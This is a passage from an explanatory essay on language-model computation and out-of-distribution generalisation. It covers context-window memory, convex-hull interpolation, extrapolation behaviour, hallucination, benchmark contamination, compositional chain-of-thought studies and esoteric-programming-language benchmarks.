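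What the whole system can compute therefore depends on how the outer program handles text that doesn't fit in the window. Cui, Wei and He compare several methods in *Position*, a 2026 paper. If the program replaces older text with a summary of limited length, the system has a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical or whether two arbitrarily long numbers have been added correctly. If the program adds exactly one token to the end for each one it drops from the front, the memory is as large as the input but cannot grow. A system that can add two tokens at a time, or read and write an external memory, can be universal.

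The size of the window also limits a model's memory more than its running time. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that fixed-size transformers with a window of s tokens can solve the same yes-or-no problems as Turing machines with about s cells of tape, provided the window is at least as long as the input. The model uses the window as a queue. As the oldest tokens drop out at the front, it copies the information it still needs to the end of the text. It can therefore run for far more steps than the window has tokens, which matters for puzzles that take little memory but many steps.

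### Running a program and finding one

Universality means a model can carry out a program someone supplies, but not that it can come up with one. A home computer from the 1980s was universal apart from its limited memory, and it did nothing useful until somebody wrote software for it.

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that when a model fails at a task that some program could do, the failure is in principle due to the prompt, because a suitable prompt must exist. They acknowledge that this prompt may be long, unstructured and hard to find. It may also have to contain the whole solution method, in which case whoever wrote the prompt has already solved the problem. If some program could derive relativity from the physics of 1915, a prompt could make a model run it. Misra claims that a model trained on that physics would not find the derivation, and universality doesn't contradict this. It also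 doesn't contradict Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's claim that no program could find new uses for things.

Li and Wang point out that a transformer could in principle run Leonid Levin's universal search, a general method for finding programs. The search runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time and checks their outputs. It solves any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and it is slower than the best program only by a constant factor. But that factor roughly doubles with each extra bit in the best program. For a program of 1,000 bits it is about 10^301, so the method is useless in practice.

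Training is a far better way of finding procedures, but it can miss ones that exist. He and colleagues gave their small networks a variant of the shuffling task that a single pass can solve at any length with the right weights. Without a chain, the trained networks got only a quarter of the long lists right. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proved that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt and an unlimited window, but noted that a model need not learn to do so.

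Even a model that knows the right procedure may not carry it out reliably. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, was given the original task in words by He and colleagues. Using its full chain of thought, it gave the right answer 62% of the time after four moves and 29% after eight. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, notes that models can solve research-level mathematics but still struggle to multiply two numbers or fill in a small Sudoku without outside help.

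### Tools and external memory

Developers get around this weakness by connecting the model to ordinary software. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a line of Python, and the software runs it and returns the result. To multiply two 50-digit numbers, the model only has to copy them correctly into one line of code. The weights stay the same, unlike in methods that update them during use.

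Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, works this way. It can read and write files on the user's computer, run programs and read their output. When a long session fills the context window, it can replace the earlier part with a summary. According to the analysis by Cui and colleagues, summaries alone would leave it with a fixed amount of memory, but it can still read back details it has saved to a file.

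Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python is universal whatever network it contains, because the Python interpreter is already universal. The network chooses which program to write and judges whether the result makes sense. Both depend on what it has learned, and the interpreter will run even a badly chosen program.

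## What lies outside the training distribution, and how do networks behave there?

A model's ability to run any program doesn't determine how it responds to an input unlike its training data. Jeremy Howard, who co-developed one of the first modern language models in 2018, argued in a March 2026 podcast interview that models cannot go outside their training distribution, or at least not well. He says his research takes a model past the edge of its training data several times a day, and that it then goes from being very clever to not understanding basic facts about the world. Testing this claim requires a definition of "outside", and researchers use at least three.

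### Three definitions

One geometric definition uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction for a new point inside the hull is interpolation, and one for a point outside it is extrapolation. If the training inputs are 2, 5 and 9, a prediction for 7 is interpolation and one for 10 is extrapolation. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) adds a further case, hyperpolation, in which the new point differs from the training points in a direction in which they never varied. For example, all the training points may lie on one line across the sheet while the new point lies off it.

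The second definition, almost no probability under the training distribution, is the usual meaning of "out-of-distribution". It has to apply to kinds of text, because nearly every individual long text is extremely improbable. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues explain in a 2024 paper, also titled *Position*, why training constrains a model's behavior on such inputs so little. Training reduces the average error, weighted by each text's probability. If one prompt in a trillion is of a certain kind, raising the error on those prompts by 10 raises the average by only 10^−11. Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Three versions had the same error on ordinary test strings but behaved very differently when continuing prompts that cannot begin a valid string, such as "abaa". Two of the three had received extra training on such prompts.

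The third definition, which is about structure, counts a question as new if the training data contain no semantic duplicate of it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a semantic duplicate of a test question as a training example that is enough to solve the question once a model has learned to solve the example, no matter how differently the two are worded.

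These definitions can classify the same point differently. Suppose the training points lie on a circle. The centre is inside their convex hull but has zero probability under the training distribution. A new point on the circle is as typical as the others, yet it lies outside the polygon they form. Similarly, the sum of two particular 30-digit numbers has probably never appeared in any text, but a model that has learned to add other 30-digit numbers needs no new method to compute it.

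### The convex hull dispute

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that neural networks almost never interpolate in the geometric sense, which requires a new point to lie inside the convex hull of the training data. Until then, it was a common view that networks only interpolate. A point lies outside the hull if it is further out in some direction than every training point. On a line there are only two directions to check, so with 99 random training points, a new random point falls outside 2% of the time. An image of 100 pixels is a point in 100 dimensions, where there are far more directions in which it could be extreme.

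Their argument starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Take N training points at random from a ball in d dimensions, along with one new point. As d grows, the probability that the new point lies inside the hull tends to

- 1 if N > 2^(d/2) / d
- 0 if N < 2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100, the threshold is 2^50 / 100, so it would take about 1.1 × 10^13 (11 trillion) training points before new ones usually fell inside. For d = 200, the threshold is about 6 × 10^27. These figures are approximate, since the theorem is exact only in the limit and real data do not fill a ball evenly.

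Real images showed the same trend. Balestriero and colleagues used a network that describes each image with 512 numbers, picked some of those numbers at random, and used them to compare 100,000 test images with a million training images. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell from 90% with 10 numbers to 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. The dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, so it doesn't help if the data lie on a thin curve, as the circle shows. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that networks work well while extrapolating, so whether a point is inside the hull is a poor guide to performance.

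Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the earlier measurements were made in the wrong space. The experiments used small networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and that represent each image as 128 numbers in their last hidden layer. Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, on that layer's output. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in this compressed space nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. This result doesn't contradict the earlier measurements, because it concerns the compressed space and not the 128 numbers themselves.

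With 16 numbers, only about half of the test images were inside, so Bonnasse-Gahot could check whether being inside predicted a correct answer. It was an unreliable predictor, and distance to the nearest training image predicted accuracy better.

Both studies are several years old and concern image classifiers, but the disagreement over the word has continued. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that most of this supposed extrapolation can also be understood as interpolation along a lower-dimensional surface that contains the data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of a network that learns sin x from values of x between −π and π. A test at 3π is clearly extrapolation. But if the network receives the pair (sin x, cos x) instead of x, every input lands on the same circle as the training data, and the paper calls the same test interpolation.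 By the hull definition, a new point on that circle would still count as outside.

"Interpolation" therefore describes where an input lies in a particular space, so nobody can check the claim that a model only interpolates without knowing which space is meant. Even if the claim is true, the model's answers may be right or wrong. Critics have better evidence for the weaker claim that models become less reliable as inputs get further from the training data.

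Howard uses "interpolation" more broadly, for any recombination of things in the training data. His example is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, which Anthropic had Claude write in the programming language Rust. He calls this interpolation between Rust code and existing compilers. His evidence is a design choice that the new compiler shares with LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now regards that choice as a mistake and says no other compiler made it. This is good evidence that the model copied that part. But if every combination of earlier ideas counts as interpolation, however abstract, it is hard to say what a model would have to write to show that it wasn't interpolating. Similarly, saying that a model failed because it reached the edge of its training data explains the failure only if someone could have predicted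 where that edge was.

### Why the boundary is unknown for models trained on the web

Nobody can write down the probabilities of all the texts that might appear on the web. Developers have only a sample, their training text, and many don't publish it. Even when they do, a search for a test question's exact words misses paraphrases, translations and more general versions of the same problem.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such searches miss for Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They searched 1% of its pretraining text and all the data from its later training, then had another language model judge whether the closest matches were duplicates. They found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a set from the competitive programming website CodeForces. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function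 that flattens nested lists, and the training data contained a function that does the same thing with different code. These figures are minimums, because the search covered little of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates. The best of the standard filters that developers use to remove test questions caught only 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces and an even smaller share for MBPP.

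They also tested how much duplicates help by fine-tuning Olmo 3, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. When they used duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half without duplicates. It did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, though the model was close to guessing on those from the start. Training on texts that resembled the questions without duplicating them barely changed the score. In a more realistic test, duplicates made up four in every 10,000 training examples, the rate Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for real data, and accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

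A benchmark score can mislead even if the model has never seen the questions it gets right. The model has learned something that carries over to new questions, but possibly only to those of the same type, while readers take the score as a measure of general reasoning.

The problem appeared earlier in image models. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, seemed unusually good at recognising objects in drawings and other artistic renderings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP models trained on web images with such renderings removed did significantly worse on them. Much of CLIP's apparent skill had come from similar pictures in its training data.

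Researchers who need to be sure that an input is unfamiliar can control the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small model trained from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain essentially no spelling mistakes, so any typo is out-of-distribution. Other researchers invent new tasks or train models only on text from before a certain date. Even when the inputs are known to be unfamiliar, one test covers only one kind of novelty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model may look robust on a benchmark that resembles its pretraining data but still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

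### Do fitted curves run wild?

Howard's theoretical reason for expecting failure is an analogy with curve fitting. A fitted curve can shoot off in any direction beyond the points it was fitted to, and he sees a language model as the same thing in many more dimensions.

Some curves do behave like this. The polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

matches sin x to within 0.007 everywhere between −π and π. At 3π, where sin x is 0, the polynomial is about 796. With slightly noisy data from the inner range, nobody could tell which of the two functions had produced them.

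Neural networks usually extrapolate less wildly. Many simple ones use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their output consists of straight pieces joined together, and the last piece continues forever. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) considers such a network trained on x² for x between −3 and 3. Near 3, the curve has a slope of about 6, so the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36, and the gap grows as x increases. The paper also reports training a network with GELU, a smoother function common in transformers. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

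The same behaviour can produce correct answers. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value of x, whose graph is two straight lines meeting at zero, extrapolates almost perfectly if the training data include the corner. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its data only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This is a strong claim to base largely on small networks and simple functions. Practical results are also often better than theory guarantees. *Into the danger zone* (2026) cites a growing body of work in scientific computing in which trained networks generalise well much further from their data than pessimistic guarantees imply.

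Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a transformer within bounds, can also prevent runaway outputs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies idealised networks with infinitely wide layers. It shows that without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit, but that a single layer normalisation step anywhere in the network keeps the output after training bounded for every training set, however distant the input. In experiments with small real networks, those without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off.

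A network whose output levels off outside its training data is no more intelligent than one whose output keeps growing. When the data came from a straight line, the plain network gave the right kind of continuation and the stable network didn't. But levelling off does mean that Howard's image doesn't literally fit a language model, which has layer normalisation throughout and ends in a softmax whose probabilities cannot exceed one.

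### Drifting towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's output often drifts towards the best constant guess as its inputs become less like the training data. This guess is the single prediction that would give the lowest average training error if the network had to ignore its input. For a network that estimates a quantity by minimising squared error, it is the average of the training answers. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each label in the training data, so a classifier trained on equal numbers of all ten digits would give each digit a probability of 10%.

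They tested this on eight datasets, mostly images but also product reviews, using three measures of error. They used both transformers and convolutional networks, which are designed for images. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a separate classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The better the classifier did, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant guess. Some networks predicted both a value and a margin of uncertainty, and the margin grew on unfamiliar inputs, which rules out the explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

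A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a list of numbers, called biases, that are the same for every input. Training tunes the matrices to the few directions in which the training data vary. An unfamiliar input has less of its content in those directions, so its signal weakens from layer to layer and the biases come to dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone produce something close to the best constant guess.

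Suppose 80% of the training pictures show cats and 20% show dogs. If the final layer's biases are 1.39 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", softmax turns them into 80% and 20%. A clear picture of a dog might add 5 to the "dog" logit, raising its probability to 97%. A picture of random static adds almost nothing to either logit, so the network still answers "cat" with 80% confidence.

The drift towards a constant guess has known exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a network, the internal signal grew and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but guessed higher ages when speckled noise was added. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore trigger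 a learned feature by accident instead of causing the drift, and they had no complete account of when each happens.

Where the drift does occur, developers can choose which output the network drifts towards. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible action. The reward was 1 for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A blind guess scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction gives declining the highest reward. The network declined more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never did, because declining was never the right answer in its training.

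Rocha and colleagues have since reconciled the two accounts. Outside the training distribution, networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation produce increasingly extreme values, while those with normalisation or a softmax tend to settle on a constant. Neither kind of network computes the true rule. They add that the constant may be more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

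### From constant guesses to hallucinations

The best constant guess for a language model is the overall frequency of each token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that language models fall back on these frequencies when very uncertain. The researchers also identified individual neurons, the basic units of a layer, that push the prediction towards or away from these frequencies.

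But a strange prompt usually contains familiar parts. *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (Bau and Andreas, 2021) tested small language models on sentences that took an unexpected turn, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". The models' predictions were close to a blend of what would normally follow the last word and what would normally follow the rest of the sentence. So the models used the available clues in a regular way even on inputs that should almost never occur.

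When asked a hard question, chatbots are more likely to hallucinate, giving a fluent and plausible answer that is false, than to produce a string of common words. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) traced this to a similar fallback. When fine-tuning includes questions whose answers the base model doesn't know, the model can still reduce its error by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. It then gives the same sort of answer to other questions whose answers it doesn't know.

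They tested this with Llama 2 7B, an open model now several generations old. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C. The more unfamiliar a new question was, the closer the model came to giving B and C a 50% probability each. When the training answers were spread evenly over all four letters, the model's guesses were too.

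On open-ended questions, the model fell back on inventing answers if training had paired unfamiliar questions with their true answers. If training had paired them with "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead. Spreading the same number of "I don't know" labels over questions at random did not have this effect, so the labels had to be paired with unfamiliar questions. Reinforcement learning worked similarly. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options was worth −1.75 on average. Models learned to guess when declining lost 3 points and to decline when it carried no penalty.

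More recent research on Claude, described in IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, found that the model declines to answer unfamiliar questions by default. Circuits that respond to "known entities" override this default, sometimes wrongly. A familiar name could then be enough to trigger an answer even if the model knows little about the person.

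## Can models solve kinds of task they were not trained on?

A network that moves towards a constant guess, or blends the clues it recognises, will not solve a new kind of task. But if all the parts of a new task are familiar, a model might solve it by combining them. The clearest evidence on this comes from small models with controlled training data.

### Keeping one rule when another is broken

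Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained small networks on artificial languages that each obey two rules. One is the language from Reizinger and colleagues' experiment, in which some a's are followed by the same number of b's, as in "aabb". Its first rule is that the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and its second is that the a's come first. After training, the network has to continue a prompt such as "bbaab". No continuation can satisfy the second rule, because the prompt already has a b before an a. The network can still satisfy the first by adding one a and stopping, which gives "bbaaba". Mészáros and colleagues use the term "rule extrapolation" for following one rule when the prompt has broken the other.

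Low training error doesn't guarantee that a model can solve kinds of task it wasn't trained on. A network could have learned to count the a's at the start, write that many b's and stop. This procedure fits every training string, but it gives no reason to end "bbaab" with an a.

The study compared transformers with three designs that read a text one token at a time and carry a memory of fixed size: the LSTM from the 1990s, an extended version called xLSTM, and the more recent Mamba. The table shows how often each network, given a prompt that broke one rule, still followed the other. "Chance" is the score of a program that picks every token with equal probability.

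| Rule that can still be kept | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 15% | 38% | 44% | 30% | 66% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.3% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 19% |
| Square brackets paired and properly nested | 13% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
| Square brackets paired, in any nesting | 13% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 98% |
| Even number of a's (after an initial b) | 50% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 45% |
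| Even number of a's (after a block of b's) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |

The transformer did best on the first three languages and worst on the last two. But on those two it also broke the even-number rule most of the time after ordinary prompts, so it had failed to learn the rule. Telling odd from even is a known weakness of transformers. The scores are somewhat inflated because they average the best accuracy that each of five training runs reached at any point.

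Mészáros and colleagues suggest that networks keep a rule because they tend to learn simple explanations of their data. During training on the a's and b's, their transformer first learned the easier rule, putting the a's before the b's, and later learned to match the numbers. They also describe an ideal predictor that weighs every program consistent with the training data, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Nobody could run such a predictor, and its link to real networks is their conjecture.

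### Do learned steps combine?

A model that has learned the steps of a task might be able to carry them out in new combinations. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* with a set of artificial tasks called DataAlchemy. The tasks use two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves every letter one place to the right and the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes EAPPL. Each problem gives a four-letter string and two operations, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. The standard network was tiny, with four layers and a hidden dimension of 32.

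Two operations can form four ordered pairs. Zhao and colleagues trained a network on three of them and tested it on the fourth, which repeats one operation. The network solved every problem that used the pairs it had trained on, but only 0.01% of those that used the new pair. Its intermediate reasoning on the new pair was correct every time, but it then finished as if it had been given a similar pair from its training. The few right answers were coincidences. For example, both operations turn ANAN into NANA, so confusing them still gives the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible strings (0.006%) have this property, which is enough to explain the score.

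In another test, the network trained on the two different operations in only one order, then had to apply them in the reverse order. It got every answer right, although every chain of thought was wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the network could follow the steps it knew and still get the correct string.

Changes in length and format also caused failures. A network trained on four-letter strings got no strings of three or five letters right, and tended to add or drop letters to make its output four letters long. One trained on two-step problems failed on problems with one or three steps. Inserting meaningless tokens into the prompt hurt performance more than deleting tokens, and changes to the letters or the operations mattered far more than changes to the rest of the wording.

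Most of these failures were easy to repair. The network quickly learned an unseen combination after further training on about 70 strings, roughly 0.015% of the new kind of problem. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. They conclude that chain of thought is "a brittle mirage" and that the principle extends to large models, though they did not test any.

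Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They consider a task of T steps in which the model writes k tokens per step, and training covers the individual steps but never the whole task. The model uses the same weights for every step, and each step starts from a written state that contains everything it needs. If the final answer is wrong, there must have been a first step that went wrong after all the earlier ones were correct. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of each step's chance of a mistake when the earlier steps are correct. With nine steps and a 1% risk at each, it is at most 9%.

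To connect this to training, Liang and colleagues use the same prediction error as in pretraining. Under greedy decoding, a model writes a wrong token only if the correct one has a probability of at most 1/2, so the error on that token is at least −log(1/2) = log 2, or about 0.69. Averaged over the k tokens of the step, it is at least 0.69/k. A low average error on a step therefore means that mistakes are rare, which leads to the bound

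error on the whole task ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (error on step 1 + … + error on step T)

where B is the most that a single token can add to the error. Every term on the right concerns a single step, so the bound holds even if the model has never seen the complete task.

They also worked out how the amount of training data matters. Because one set of weights handles all the steps, examples of one step help with the others. With n examples per step, the part of the bound that comes from limited data grows in proportion to √(T/n), so going from one step to nine triples it, whereas estimating each step separately would multiply it by nine. The sum of the step errors can still grow in proportion to T.

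For the experiments, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on sequences of six symbols and five operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps in total. The models then had to solve problems of various lengths:

| Length of training problems | Chain of thought | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
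|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| 3 steps | No | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

In a further test, the researchers left one operation out of all the multi-step training problems, so the training data included that operation only on its own. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on which operation was left out. The DataAlchemy network could not do this kind of recombination.

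### How both results can hold

The theorem of Liang and colleagues assumes that each step in the new task resembles the steps in training. If it doesn't, the bound gains an extra term for every step, which measures how much the model's error on that step could differ from its error in training. That term could be large in DataAlchemy. Its training problems never showed an operation by itself, and they all had the same number of steps and letters. With so few combinations, memorising each pair of operations as a single recipe fits the data as well as learning two operations that can be recombined. Qwen3-4B was trained on five operations, in many orders or separately, after learning from a vast amount of ordinary text. The two studies differ in all these respects, so they cannot show which difference matters most.

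The results for Qwen3-4B also give some support to Zhao and colleagues' view. The model trained on single steps solved 92% of three-step problems. If it had been equally reliable at every step of longer problems, it would have solved 92% × 92% × 92%, or about 78%, of the nine-step ones, but it solved only 22%. So individual steps must have become harder as the problems got longer, perhaps because a list of nine operations looks unlike anything in the training data. Adding some longer problems to the training set removed most of the decline.

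### Rare tasks and improbable answers

For large models, researchers can estimate how common a task is from samples of web text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) used such estimates in *Embers of autoregression* to predict where models would fail. One task was to decode a shift cipher, in which the writer moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places. The decoding procedure is the same for every shift, but a shift of 13, popular on web forums for hiding spoilers, is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded at least half of the messages correctly for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and less than 3% for every other shift.

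The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded the hidden message correctly 51% of the time when it was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The probability of the input usually had little effect, except when the model had to recall a fact, such as the birthday of a less famous person.

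McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer's probability with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer)

In a cipher, only one answer fits the input, so P(answer) should make no difference. But a model that reads the cipher imperfectly gives other answers some probability too. In one coded message, some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded this as "were changed". Suppose the model's reading of the letters favours "chanted" by nine to one, but "changed" is 100 times more likely in such a sentence. The odds are then 100 to 9 in favour of "changed", and the model gives the right word only about 8% of the time.

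The study asked for answers directly, without a chain of thought, and claimed only that improbable cases are harder for models. Reasoning models write long chains of thought by default, and the same equation suggests that the effect should shrink wherever the chain removes uncertainty about the answer. For example, a model that reliably decodes a message letter by letter has little need to guess which sentence is likely, though the effect should return when the model loses track of the decoding.

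*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested whether 126 versions of language models could count the identical letters in a list without using tools. The test begins with 16 lists of around 32 letters and moves on to longer ones while the average error stays below 5% of the length. Every model lost count abruptly, at a length far short of its context window. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, counted correctly up to a certain length and then began to answer with numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when these were far off. Across all the models, wrong answers were often multiples of 10 or 100. McCoy and colleagues had found in 2024 that models counted words more accurately when the answer was a multiple of 10, so models still tend to give common numbers when they lose count.

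More reasoning did little to prevent this. Versions of the same model that reasoned before answering often used several times as many tokens, but their limits rose only slightly or fell. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model that made its first mistake at 27 letters, Dai and Fan found a pattern in the model's intermediate numbers that rose in step with the count and broke down at the same length as the answers.

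Dai and Fan conclude that all models lack open-ended logical generalisation, but their test seems too special to support so broad a conclusion. Because the letters in the list are identical, a model that tries to count them step by step has difficulty telling which one it has reached, and one line of Python could count them exactly. The test does show that a model can follow a simple rule without a mistake for a long time and then fail suddenly, while its answers look as confident as before. Dai and Fan found the same sudden failure in a second task, where models had to count records that met a condition and ignore the rest, and the best model managed 416.

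### Languages drawn at random

Counting is a familiar task, however long the list. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tests models on unfamiliar rules, which a computer drew at random. Each rule is a small machine with three states that reads the letters a, b and c. Each letter moves the machine to another state or leaves it where it is, and each state has an output of 0 or 1. For example, a machine might output 1 whenever the number of a's so far is even, so it would label the string "abca" as a0 b0 c0 a1. The model sees 30 letters with the outputs for the first 29 and has to predict the last output.

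Gupta and colleagues compared the models with a simple program that looks for an earlier occurrence of the last five symbols in the sequence and copies what came next. If there is no match, it tries the last four, and so on. This program was right 93.5% of the time. All the language models scored lower, from 67% to 89%, and GPT-5, the newest at the time, scored 84%. In a second task, the models were given 30 strings that a machine accepts and had to complete another one. The simple program scored 91.7% and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 82.8%. The examples contained enough information to do better, because a search through all possible three-state machines solved practically every problem.

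When the prompt described what kind of rule to look for, GPT-5's prediction accuracy rose to 96.7%, matching the exhaustive search, and that of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, rose from 75% to 92%. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length by default, did not improve. So the reasoning models could work out an unfamiliar rule from examples, but they did much worse when they also had to discover that a three-state machine generated the data. The description helped less in the completion task, where GPT-5 reached 87.5% at best and one version of the prompt lowered its score. The GPT-5 figures come from only 30 random languages, and newer models may do better.

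### Programming languages with little training data

Programming offers a more practical test, because the same problem can be set in a common language and in a rare one. Researchers have set Python problems to a model trained only on text from before 1931. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models trained on the modern web in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as jokes or puzzles. All five are universal in Turing's sense, so any problem that can be solved in Python can also be solved in each of them. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 684,596 projects are tagged Python, 2,028 are tagged Brainfuck, and 11 are tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

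Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and open or close a loop. Even to print the letter A, whose code is 65, a program must raise a cell to 65 one unit at a time or use a loop to do so. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of symbols that the computer can read in any direction. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect.

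The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and a program must pass six hidden tests to count as correct. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. With full documentation for the esoteric languages but no way to run their code, they solved at most 6% of the problems in Befunge-98, 3% in Brainfuck and none in Whitespace. Taking eight samples instead of one hardly helped. The best result in these languages with any method of prompting was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output. Every problem that any model solved in the esoteric languages was from the easiest of four difficulty levels.

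The models failed in two ways. In Whitespace and Unlambda, a language built entirely from functions, GPT-5.4 rarely produced a program that ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid, and a common fault was a small slip in translation, such as stopping one cell too far along. Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap of 89 percentage points between Python and the esoteric languages to unfamiliarity. But the inventors of these languages made them awkward for everybody, and a Brainfuck program can need thousands of commands, all of them correct, so the comparison with Python cannot separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

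A follow-up suggests that much of the difficulty was in writing long programs blind. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six models the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda. This time the models worked as agents that could edit files and run programs as often as they liked. Each had three chances per problem to submit a solution to the hidden tests, and kept its files from one problem to the next. The table shows the share of problems solved:

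| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 21% | 14% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 scored zero in Whitespace when it could not run its code. But access to an interpreter doesn't guarantee a high score. In an earlier test reported on the EsoLang-Bench website, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored only 13.8% in Brainfuck even with an interpreter. These models date from early 2026 or before and are no longer the newest.

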